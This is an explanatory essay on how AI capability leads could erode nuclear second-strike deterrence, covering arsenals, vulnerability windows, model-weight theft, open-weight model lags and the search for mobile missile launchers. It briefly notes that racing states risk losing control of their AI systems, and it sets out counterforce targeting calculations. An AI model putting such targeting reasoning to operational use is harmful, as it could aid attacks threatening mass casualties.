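# AI capabilities that could undermine nuclear deterrence, and why their timing matters

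## What nuclear deterrence rests on and how it could fail

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the would-be attacker expect nuclear retaliation it could not bear. It has shaped relations between the great powers since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended the American monopoly. The threat works only if enough of the victim's weapons would still function after an attack, and for most of that time no attacker could be confident of disabling enough of them. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that advanced AI could give one state that confidence, and that a lead of a few months over its rivals might be enough.

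Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained the basic logic of deterrence on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A state can deter an adversary by making its goal look too difficult or too uncertain to achieve, or by making the penalty for acting outweigh the gain. Nuclear weapons deter mostly through the penalty. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. A large arsenal is not enough, because an enemy could destroy a thousand warheads kept in one depot by hitting a single target. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, striking first amounts to suicide, a condition called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank,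 dates MAD from the late 1950s in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), which describes how AI might end it.

MAD limits war and bullying between nuclear states but does not end them. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States has limited leverage over anything Russia cares about enough to take nuclear risks. He says contests between nuclear states depend more on the "balance of nerves" than on the balance of power. A state that lost its second-strike capability would lose this protection. It would still have its army and factories, but its rival could threaten it with nuclear attack and have little fear of retaliation.

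In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must from then on be to avert them. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, cites Brodie in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) and adds that nuclear-armed states have continued to ask much more of their militaries. Planners kept working on counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. The most ambitious version is a disarming first strike, which leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Damage limitation aims only to reduce the retaliation, and strategists disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

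### Silos, trucks and submarines

One of the three main ways nuclear states protect their missiles is to keep them in silos, which are reinforced underground shafts with heavy lids. Anyone with commercial satellite images can map silos, so they rely on their strength to survive an attack. Pimpale notes that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon, and that silo missiles also react fastest and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt.

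Having many silos also makes a nuclear force harder to destroy. Since 2020, China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, spaced about three kilometres apart. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports no widespread loading in imagery from several commercial satellite companies, but acknowledges that it may have happened unseen. An attacker with no better information would have to target all 320 silos.

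A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It relies on concealment, because an attacker who knows where it is can easily destroy it. The crew can park under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, and then move. Russia and China both field such launchers. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways.

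The third hiding place is the sea. A nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine, or SSBN, can stay submerged for months, and radar barely penetrates seawater. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. Britain's whole deterrent depends on SSBNs. It keeps one at sea at all times, carrying about 40 warheads.

Bombers add flexibility but are vulnerable to a surprise attack, because they and their weapons sit at a few well-known bases. Russia stores its deployed bomber weapons at two bases.

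### Where the warheads are

No state publishes a full account of its arsenal, and outside analysts lost their best official data on Russian and American forces when the New START treaty lapsed in February 2026. The most widely used estimates come from a small group at the Federation of American Scientists, two of whom also write the annual chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That chapter (Kristensen and Korda 2026, in *World nuclear forces*) is the source of the January 2026 figures for the table below, which covers the long-range forces of the United States and Russia and, for China, regional missiles too. "Assigned" warheads are those a state has set aside for a kind of launcher. "Deployed" warheads are already on missiles or at bomber bases, and the other assigned warheads are in storage.

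| State | Silos | Mobile launchers | Submarines | Bombers | Total assigned | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 0 | 1,895 | 805 | 3,500 | 1,670 |
| Russia | 534 | 558 | 928 | 586 | 2,606 | 1,796 |
| China | 221 | 288 | 72 | 20 | 601 | perhaps 34 |

The split of Russia's land-based warheads between silos and trucks comes from adding up the entries in a more detailed table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), because the chapter does not give one. The Chinese split also comes from adding up warheads across missile types, and it leaves out about 19 warheads that China may have made for missiles not yet in service.

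The United States keeps most of its deployed warheads, about 970, on submarines. Another 400 are in silos, one per silo, and about 300 are at bomber bases. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, which carry about 892 of its deployed warheads, compared with 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Roughly half of the warheads assigned to its land-based missiles are for missiles carried by just 198 trucks.

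These numbers are less certain than they look. A separate January 2026 count, *Current status*, also gives 198 mobile launchers but puts Russia's deployed warheads at about 1,530. Even the matching launcher counts deserve some caution, because outside analysts often build on one another's figures, a habit Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

China, by contrast, stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers. Of its 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 343 are silos and 132 are trucks. It also has 300 launchers for the intermediate-range DF-26, which cannot reach the American mainland and accounts for about 100 of the warheads in the mobile column. China has six SSBNs. The arsenal is growing, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, so an attacker would have to plan for a larger force than today's.

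The same technical advance would threaten the United States, Russia and China very unequally. A reliable way of finding missile-carrying trucks would greatly threaten China and Russia but not the United States. A reliable way of finding submarines anywhere in the ocean would hurt the United States most.

### Three routes to defeating retaliation

Lalwani names three ways in which a state could take away a rival's second strike.

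A state could undermine nuclear deterrence by destroying an adversary's whole arsenal before any of it is used. To do this, it would need to know where every submarine and mobile launcher is and have a weapon ready to hit each of them.

An attacker could disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) instead of the weapons themselves. These systems warn of an attack, help leaders decide how to respond, and carry their orders to the crews. Without them, a government could not order a launch even if its missiles were intact.

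Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival's retaliation would no longer be a credible threat.

An attacker could combine these routes. As Pimpale notes, the stronger a country's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be. Partial success on one route therefore helps if the others can cover the rest. This makes the attacker's task somewhat easier than it looks when each obstacle is considered separately, but each route still has to work in the actual attack, without a full rehearsal and against an enemy trying to make it fail.

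### Why it has to happen all at once

One reason is that a single surviving submarine can do so much damage that an attacker who found all the others would still have failed by most definitions. An American SSBN carries about 90 warheads on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an arms-control advocacy group. Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry 200.

A disarming first strike is also hard because an attack on one part of the force alerts the rest. If the attacker sinks the submarines and plans to destroy the missile trucks a day later, by then the trucks will have left their garrisons, the bombers will be in the air, and the silo crews may already have fired. The attacker therefore needs accurate positions for everything that moves at the same moment, and weapons that arrive at nearly the same time.

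How much time the victim has depends on its posture. Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor evidence of an attack, before the warheads land. It largely cancels the attacker's advantage against silos, because the missiles have already left when the warheads arrive. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Its published nuclear policy, last revised in 2024, allows for nuclear use if Russia has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it, or if an attack on critical state or military infrastructure would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. An attacker therefore could not count on disabling Russian command networks before a strike without provoking a nuclear response.

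China seems to be moving in a similar direction, though how far is in dispute. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues, who describe the episode, could not tell whether the battalion had a nuclear or a conventional role. They think the evidence is at least as consistent with China wanting the option to fire quickly in a crisis as with a formal change of policy.

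Pimpale points out that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Against a three-to-four-minute alert, that leaves leaders perhaps six or seven minutes to believe the warning, decide, and get an order through. Under those conditions, launch on warning doesn't guarantee retaliation, but it does tighten the attacker's schedule.

China's deterrent is most vulnerable to a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of its warheads are in storage. Kristensen and colleagues argue that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to put warheads on missiles. They also say that because China's launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power could not stop it from retaliating with at least some of its missiles.

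Calling China's force safe is a strong claim. It depends on a crisis coming before any attack, and on attackers remaining unable to see into the mountains or catch what comes out of them. The second condition is in question. Well before the current generation of AI, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technological change was already eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities. Both judgements can be true, because China's force can be safe today while its margin of safety shrinks.

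### Model weights, and the two claims

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program for combining them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model does well at its training tasks. This takes enormous quantities of chips, electricity and data, as well as many failed experiments, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file, and even a very large model's weights fit on a few hard drives. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model with its original abilities, because the weights store what it learned in training. Some developers publish their weights, and strangers are running the same model within hours. A thief could do the same, and could also retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses requests. Stealing the weights does not provide the developer's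 chips, the staff who know how to build the next model, or any satellites or interceptors.

A state that builds a far better model than its rival's may have sole use of it only until someone steals the files. People often conflate two claims about that period, and both need testing.

Pimpale thinks AI could open at least one of the three routes. He argues that the obstacles have held because overcoming them at scale cost too much, not because it is physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are much more doubtful, mainly because the search problems are hard and the other side will respond, though Lalwani grants that a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities could change that assessment.

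The other claim is that a lead of a few months would be long enough to use the opening. Pimpale's argument gives this claim little support, because his attacker would first have to build and launch constellations of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors. Even if he is right about cost, it may make no difference whether a rival steals the model weights six months earlier or later. A few months would matter if part of the job were mostly software, running on sensors and weapons the attacker already has.

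## Why a few months of exclusive access might matter

To judge whether the length of a lead matters, Winter-Levy suggests comparing how fast AI progress happens and turns into a military advantage with how fast the states whose arsenals it threatens can adapt. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said this is probably the critical question. When the threatened states are slower, dangerous windows of vulnerability open. A fast takeoff, in which AI systems go from below human level to well above it in weeks or months, would make this more likely. Winter-Levy thinks it could also happen with slower progress, because governments sometimes respond late for bureaucratic or political reasons.

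### The length of the window

The comparison comes down to a short sum. Start counting in the month when one state first has a capable enough model. Conversion time is how long that state needs to turn the model into a working military capability. The target has to notice the threat, and then it needs adaptation time to restore its second-strike capability. The vulnerability window is the gap between the two finishing dates:

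window = (month when the target notices + adaptation time) − conversion time

If the answer is zero or less, the target has finished adapting before the attacker's capability works, and no window opens.

Two invented cases show how differently this can turn out. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real programme.

In the software case, the attacker has a working capability in month 3, mostly by running the model on data and equipment it already owns. The target notices in month 6 and needs 12 months to counter the capability unaided, but only 3 months with an equally good model. In the construction case, the attacker needs 48 months because it has to build a lot of hardware. The target notices the building work in month 12 and needs 24 months to counter the capability.

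| Case | Capability works | Target notices | Target has countered it | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no theft | month 3 | month 6 | month 18 | 15 months |
| Software, theft of the weights in month 8 | month 3 | month 6 | month 11 | 8 months |
| Software, theft of the weights in month 2 | month 3 | month 6 | month 9 | 6 months |
| Construction, with or without theft | month 48 | month 12 | month 36 at the latest | none |

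Even in the software case, the date of the theft matters only between months 6 and 15. Before month 6 the target doesn't know it has a problem, so having the model early doesn't speed up the repair. After month 15 the stolen model arrives too late, because the unaided work will be done by month 18 anyway. Between those dates, each month by which the attacker delays the theft adds a month to the window. (The table gives the target no credit for work it did before the theft. Crediting two months of work in the month-8 row would shorten that window by about half a month.)

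In the construction case, the target finishes a year early. Stealing the weights could only make it finish even earlier, so securing them does not affect whether a window opens.

Three months is an optimistic conversion time for the attacker in the software case. Conversion time has to include the period after engineers get the capability working and before political leaders would trust it. Winter-Levy expects testing, changes of doctrine and bureaucratic adjustment to lag well behind any technical breakthrough, especially when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

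A target can also start adapting before it notices anything specific. Nuclear states care a great deal about whether their arsenals would survive, and many countermeasures don't require advanced technology, so a government that hedged early enough might prevent a rival from ever gaining a temporary advantage. But governments don't always hedge. Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on the 1960s to the 1980s, when the Soviet navy was somewhat slow to change how it built and used its submarines. The US Navy tracked them better than people commonly acknowledge, though never well enough for a disarming first strike.

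### What the target can see

How soon the target notices depends on what the attacker still has to do once it has the model. The attacker may only need to analyse data it already holds, or it may need to get into the target's computer systems, or it may need to build things. These three kinds of threshold differ in conversion time and visibility.

Better analysis of existing intelligence is the easiest advance to hide. A major military power collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other sensor data than its analysts can examine. If a new model could suddenly interpret that backlog much better, that power would learn more about a rival's forces using only its own computers, without launching a satellite or moving a ship. Winter-Levy says other states might not know about such a breakthrough, which could therefore create more significant windows of advantage than a large building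 programme would.

The target might still find out through spies, or by guessing from what published models can do. It could also get an equally good model and run it on images of its own territory to see how much the model reveals. In the software case, this would make stealing the model early more valuable than it appears in the table. A target that stole the weights in month 2 and discovered its problem in month 3 could finish its countermeasures in month 6, leaving a window of 3 months instead of 6.

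Analysis is limited by the data that sensors collect. If no satellite passed over a valley on Tuesday, a better model can't find a truck that was parked there that day, though it might infer where the truck probably went. If existing sensors leave too many gaps, the attacker has to build more of them, which is slower and harder to keep secret than using a better model.

Gaining access to the target's systems means breaking into computer networks, such as those that carry warnings and orders. Turning an AI capability into a working attack can be fast here too, at least against ordinary software. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000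 each. But Firefox's code is public. An attacker may need months or years just to learn how a nuclear command network works, because its code isn't public.

This kind of capability is moderately hard to detect. An intruder who stays inside a network risks discovery, which Winter-Levy notes could by itself set off an escalation. The target can also close the hole without knowing that anyone had found it, by replacing a computer or installing an update. The attacker might then wrongly believe that it could still get in. Stolen weights would be especially useful to the defender, who could use the model to search its own code for the weaknesses the attacker was exploiting.

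Construction is the most visible step, because satellites have to be launched and interceptors and underwater drones have to be built in factories. Winter-Levy argues that if a state were covering the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, others would see the physical changes and have more time to respond. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that it would take two to five years to get from a sufficient AI lead to a working counterforce capability. He says that better models would at some point stop speeding up the process, because people can only run experiments so fast. He connects this to Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process you can't speed up limit the total gain from speeding up the rest.

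A target might see a building programme without understanding its purpose. Pimpale suggests an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as a constellation of data centres in space. In the construction case, the target has to recognise the threat by month 24 to finish in time. If the disguise lasted until month 30, the target would finish in month 54, leaving a six-month window. The disguise would have to survive years of launches and foreign espionage, which would be difficult, but it is the obvious way a slow programme could still surprise someone.

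An attacker that wants to coerce its rival also has a dilemma. Pimpale points out that if the attacker revealed its capability, the rival might give in without a war. But the rival would also start working on countermeasures. If the attacker in the software case announced its capability as soon as it worked, in month 3, the window would last as long as the rival took to adapt, which is 12 months unaided or 3 months with an equally capable model.

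Most plans for a disarming first strike would combine all three. The slowest essential component then determines the conversion time, and the most visible one may reveal the others. An excellent model for reading radar images won't make the strike possible in month 3 if the plan also needs interceptors that arrive in month 48.

### What a thief gains

A state that steals the weights can adapt its defences faster. It can use the model to look for flaws in its networks, work out which routines give away its launchers, and design better decoys. That is why adaptation time in the software case falls from 12 months to 3.

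The thief also gains the beginnings of an ability to attack. If it has comparable sensors and weapons, it can use the same methods against the state that built the model. If the thief in the software case takes the weights in month 2 and also needs three months for conversion, it would have a working capability in month 5, two months after the leader. The window formula leaves this out because it measures only how long the thief is vulnerable. If both states could threaten each other's arsenals, they would not necessarily be safer than if only one could.

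Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about a broader version of this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that if China stole the weights of an AI system that could do AI research, it could use them to build better systems, and might overtake the United States by being less cautious. The stolen model would be useful mainly for building better models, and China's gains would grow over time.

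*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the theft of AI models as a realistic prospect. It cites a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. At the time, people generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no quick fix of a few months would get them to level four or five. But they add that a thief can catch up only if it is skilled enough to use the model and improve it.

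China comes much closer to meeting that condition than Russia does. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time to make its arsenal more resilient, and that only a state with a comparable AI industry can use that time. Because China has such an industry, the essay considers the United States unlikely to succeed in undermining China's deterrent, even if it wins the race to human-level AI. Russia has almost no AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to rely on openly published models several years behind the best. Stealing model weights would narrow the gap for a while, but without enough chips and engineers, Russia would have to steal again when the next model came out. The unaided adaptation time is therefore probably more realistic for a state like Russia, which makes the window longer.

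The same essay notes that missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs arrived one at a time, slowly enough for rivals to adjust to each. It considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. It suggests that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike, and the Soviet Union tempted to strike first. The comparison with AI is useful, but it assumes AI would deliver finished weapons, not just designs.

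### The argument that months could be decisive

Aschenbrenner has made the most explicit claim about months, though his argument starts with leads of one to three years. In the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, the American-led coalition was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or more could then give as large a military advantage as the coalition had.

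He thinks a few months could be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In that time, AI might go from roughly human level to well beyond it. He suggests that the first such systems might provide a decisive advantage before anyone had deployed them widely. His examples are hacking that shuts down an enemy's military, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, and advanced biological weapons.

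Of these capabilities, hacking fits a short lead best, because the others need at least some manufacturing. When Aschenbrenner explains how superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent, he mostly describes things someone would have to build, such as better sensor networks to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to produce interceptors. He concludes that part of the argument by saying a couple of years' lead would mean complete dominance. His case that a lead of months would be enough to overcome nuclear weapons is much thinner than his fairly detailed case for years.

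His essay also contrasts a two-month lead with a two-year lead, but to make a point about safety rather than military power. A country only two months ahead would risk losing its lead if it slowed down to check that its AI systems were under control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, relies more on surprise than on a lead of a particular number of months. It distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", in which a state's AI lets it escape its rivals' nuclear deterrents, from "subnuclear dominance", in which the deterrents remain but one side is overwhelmingly superior below the nuclear level. Possible routes to a monopoly include making the ocean transparent enough to find submarines, locating mobile launchers and building an effective missile defence. The paper also warns that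 rivals who expected to lose their deterrent might act before that happened.

To detect submarines throughout the oceans or defend against missiles, an attacker would have to build new physical systems. Locating mobile launchers might only require better analysis, if the attacker already collects enough images. Surprise helps the attacker most in the launcher case, because it delays when the target notices.

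Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They say people who want to race seem to picture a capability level at which AI dominates everyone one level below, but progress might be smoother. An AI system at level 30 could overwhelm a rival at level 15 and still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The value of a lead of a few months would then depend on how many levels it covers, and a rapid intelligence explosion matters because it would produce many levels of progress in that time.

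They also think an intelligence explosion might undermine the advantage it creates. A state has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI systems, and the faster and less cautiously it develops them, the more likely it is to lose control. This risk gives the leader a reason to slow down just when Aschenbrenner's argument depends on it moving fastest, though even a short lead could still harm the other side.

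Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", which Winter-Levy calls underspecified because it conflates several things. Definitions of it do differ. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as enough of an advantage to achieve complete world domination. Pimpale says a state has one if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Even a state that could do this might not be able to dominate the world. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. A vulnerability window implies less than either definition. It means that for a time one target couldn't be sure of retaliating, and the attacker might not know this or be willing to risk an attack.

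### How long current leads are

No public measurement compares the secret AI systems of the United States and China. The nearest substitute is how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse.

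Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. In October 2025, it found an average lag of about three months. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag since January had averaged four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 problems and had them attack simulated computer networks. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the problems as the best closed models of February, and about as well on the networks as a closed model from the previous November.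 AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Measurement | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months |
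| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows measure different abilities in different ways, so they don't form a trend. Even within hacking, the choice of test matters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks.

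Public tests may also make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with tests whose questions are kept private and found that the public tests understated the lag by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that the data are imperfect. Some private testers ran the open models through outside hosting companies, which might have made those models perform worse.

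A lag in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so it doesn't show how much better the leader is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index. That matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model of the day scored 60. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability grows even when the lag in months stays the same. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

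These figures also cover only models that developers have released or submitted for testing, so they could miss a better model that an American or Chinese developer was using privately. Among published models, the lag of open-weight models seems a reasonable proxy for China's lag. In Epoch AI's May data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only through the company's own servers, scored 149, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152. The best American model scored 159.

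More important for nuclear deterrence, none of these studies tested whether a model could find a missile truck in radar images or a submarine in ocean noise. AISI says its results can't be used to infer abilities other than hacking, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. A state's collection of secret images and recordings, or the number of chips it has to process them, could matter more than a few months' difference between models.

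With those reservations, the lags can be applied to the software case. Suppose the rival steals nothing but develops an equal model itself in month 7. It needs three more months to counter the threat and finishes in month 10, leaving a window of 7 months. Stealing the weights in month 2 would have left a window of 6 months, so perfect security gains the attacker one month. If the rival's own model were 14 months behind, the window without theft would be 14 months, and perfect security would gain the attacker eight. On these invented numbers, guarding the weights gains the attacker little unless its lead without theft would last much longer than the lags measured in 2026.

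## Finding and tracking mobile missiles

A missile truck is unarmoured, slow and about as long as an ordinary articulated lorry, so it depends on staying hidden. To destroy these trucks, an attacker has to search the areas where they might be, detect the vehicles there, work out which are launchers, and track each launcher until a weapon arrives. Russia has 198 trucks for intercontinental missiles and China has 132, so the attacker would have to do this for well over a hundred launchers at once. A better AI model would help a great deal with some of these tasks and very little with others, which largely determines whether missile trucks belong to the software case or the construction case.

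### Searching a deployment area

Ordinary satellite photographs need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that occur over land about 30 percent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They checked a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous photography shouldn't seriously threaten a nuclear force.

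Radar works at night and through cloud, and it has two main modes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to imitate a much larger antenna. This gives a sharp picture of the ground and suits parked vehicles. Ground moving target indication (GMTI) detects moving objects by the small change in frequency of their echoes, so it can't detect a truck that has stopped. A proposal reproduced in the Stanton Foundation's *Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that neglect of such limits has led to inflated estimates of what radar satellites can do.

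Covering a large country this way is expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking missile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 percent of the time. Reaching 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing about $1 billion.

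Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5–10 million each and can show details as small as 25 centimetres, but each scans only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites would have covered. By that ratio, matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, at roughly $10–20 billion before launch costs. This rough comparison does not account for gaps in coverage, but it shows that the sensors have become affordable, although getting enough of them still depends on building hardware rather than improving software.

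AI adds most to the search by deciding where to point existing sensors and by interpreting their data. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects the breakthrough to come from frequent, unobtrusive contact with the target through many sources, including drone video, satellites, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and insiders, rather than from any single sensor technology. AI would direct this collection, identify the targets and pass them to the weapons. Much of what this requires already exists, so it is the most plausible way a new model could improve the search quickly and without being noticed.

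Bracken supports the idea partly by analogy with Uber, which combined the phone network, digital maps and payment systems into a single service. The analogy has a weakness, because Uber's drivers, unlike missile crews, want the company to know where they are.

Because satellite coverage has gaps, even a perfect model would sometimes have to estimate where a missile truck went. That estimate may be enough to direct the next satellite pass, but it is a poor basis for launching a nuclear strike.

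### Telling a launcher from a truck

A launcher can look a lot like ordinary traffic. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University measured the truck that carries China's DF-31 intercontinental missile from published photographs, using the standard width of a Chinese semi-trailer for scale. Li put it at 18 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and just under 56 tonnes with its missile. The truck is within the weight limit for China's standard roads and slightly over the usual length. Li suspects the designers gave up some range and explosive power to make it fit.

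In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher would look like an ordinary semi-truck. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet highways.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose 132 launchers are moving among 200,000 lorries, and a model recognises 95 percent of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag about 125 launchers and 200 lorries, and miss about seven launchers. A model ten times better at ruling out lorries would cut the false alarms to 20 and save the attacker many weapons, but it would still miss about seven launchers. Those matter most in a disarming strike because they could be used to retaliate. To miss fewer than one on average, the model would have to recognise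 more than 99.2 percent of the launchers.

Even so, better software could help the attacker most with identification, because a disguise changes how a truck looks but doesn't hide where it has been. If a truck left a missile base at night with an escort and then parked in a forest, a model that combined images, radio signals and traffic data might flag it as a possible launcher, even if it looked ordinary in every picture.

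The attacker would have trouble knowing whether such a model worked. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may never practise with their full set of disguises in peacetime, so an attacker could have no examples of them. It could learn from its mistakes in a long conventional war, but probably not in the run-up to a nuclear war. AI has improved a lot since 2024, when they were writing, but better AI wouldn't give the attacker the missing examples.

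A country hiding its missiles can use AI too. Groups of satellites can locate many military vehicles by their radio signals. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce convincing fake transmissions, and that deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one would be fairly cheap.

### Keeping track until a weapon arrives

When a satellite loses sight of a moving launcher, the area the launcher could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. The table shows this growth for a launcher moving at 40 km/h, assuming it can drive in any direction.

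| Time since last sighting | Farthest it could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 square km |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 square km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 square km |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 square km |

Roads make the search easier. When Li studied the problem, China had about 0.17 km of standard road for every square kilometre of territory, so the 140 square km circle would contain only about 24 km of road. After an hour, the circle would have grown to contain about 850 km of road.

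Li used this reasoning to test whether 20 DF-31 launchers could survive if the United States knew where they all were when it fired. He assumed that a submarine-launched missile would take 14 minutes to arrive and that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy any launcher within 2.875 km. Let R be the distance a truck can cover in 14 minutes, r the warhead's lethal radius and d the length of road per square kilometre. The number of warheads needed to cover every stretch of road the truck could have reached is then

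warheads per launcher = d × πR² ÷ 2r

By this calculation, the attacker needs two warheads for a truck moving at 20 km/h and eight for one moving at 40 km/h. Where roads are so dense that the attacker has to cover the whole circle, the numbers double to four and 16. The United States had far more warheads than it needed for 20 launchers, so Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect such a small force once the enemy had found it.

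China's force has grown since then. By the same formula, destroying its 132 intercontinental launchers moving at 40 km/h would take about 1,060 to 2,110 warheads, while the United States deploys about 1,670 in total. If the launchers' positions were ten minutes old when the attacker fired, the number of warheads needed would roughly triple. Li's attacker could manage with imprecise information, but an attacker today would need to track the launchers continuously until it fired.

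Li also asked whether the United States could track the launchers. He assumed that Space Radar, a planned American system, would have 21 satellites orbiting at 1,000 km. Each could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next one took over. A launcher's crew could interrupt the tracking in several ways.

The simplest way for a missile truck to avoid radar detection is to drive beside something tall. Li calculated that if a truck passed three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, the radar would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Hills beside the road gave similar protection, and on a road lined with trees the radar had almost no chance of detecting the truck. The radar also couldn't detect moving vehicles almost directly below it.

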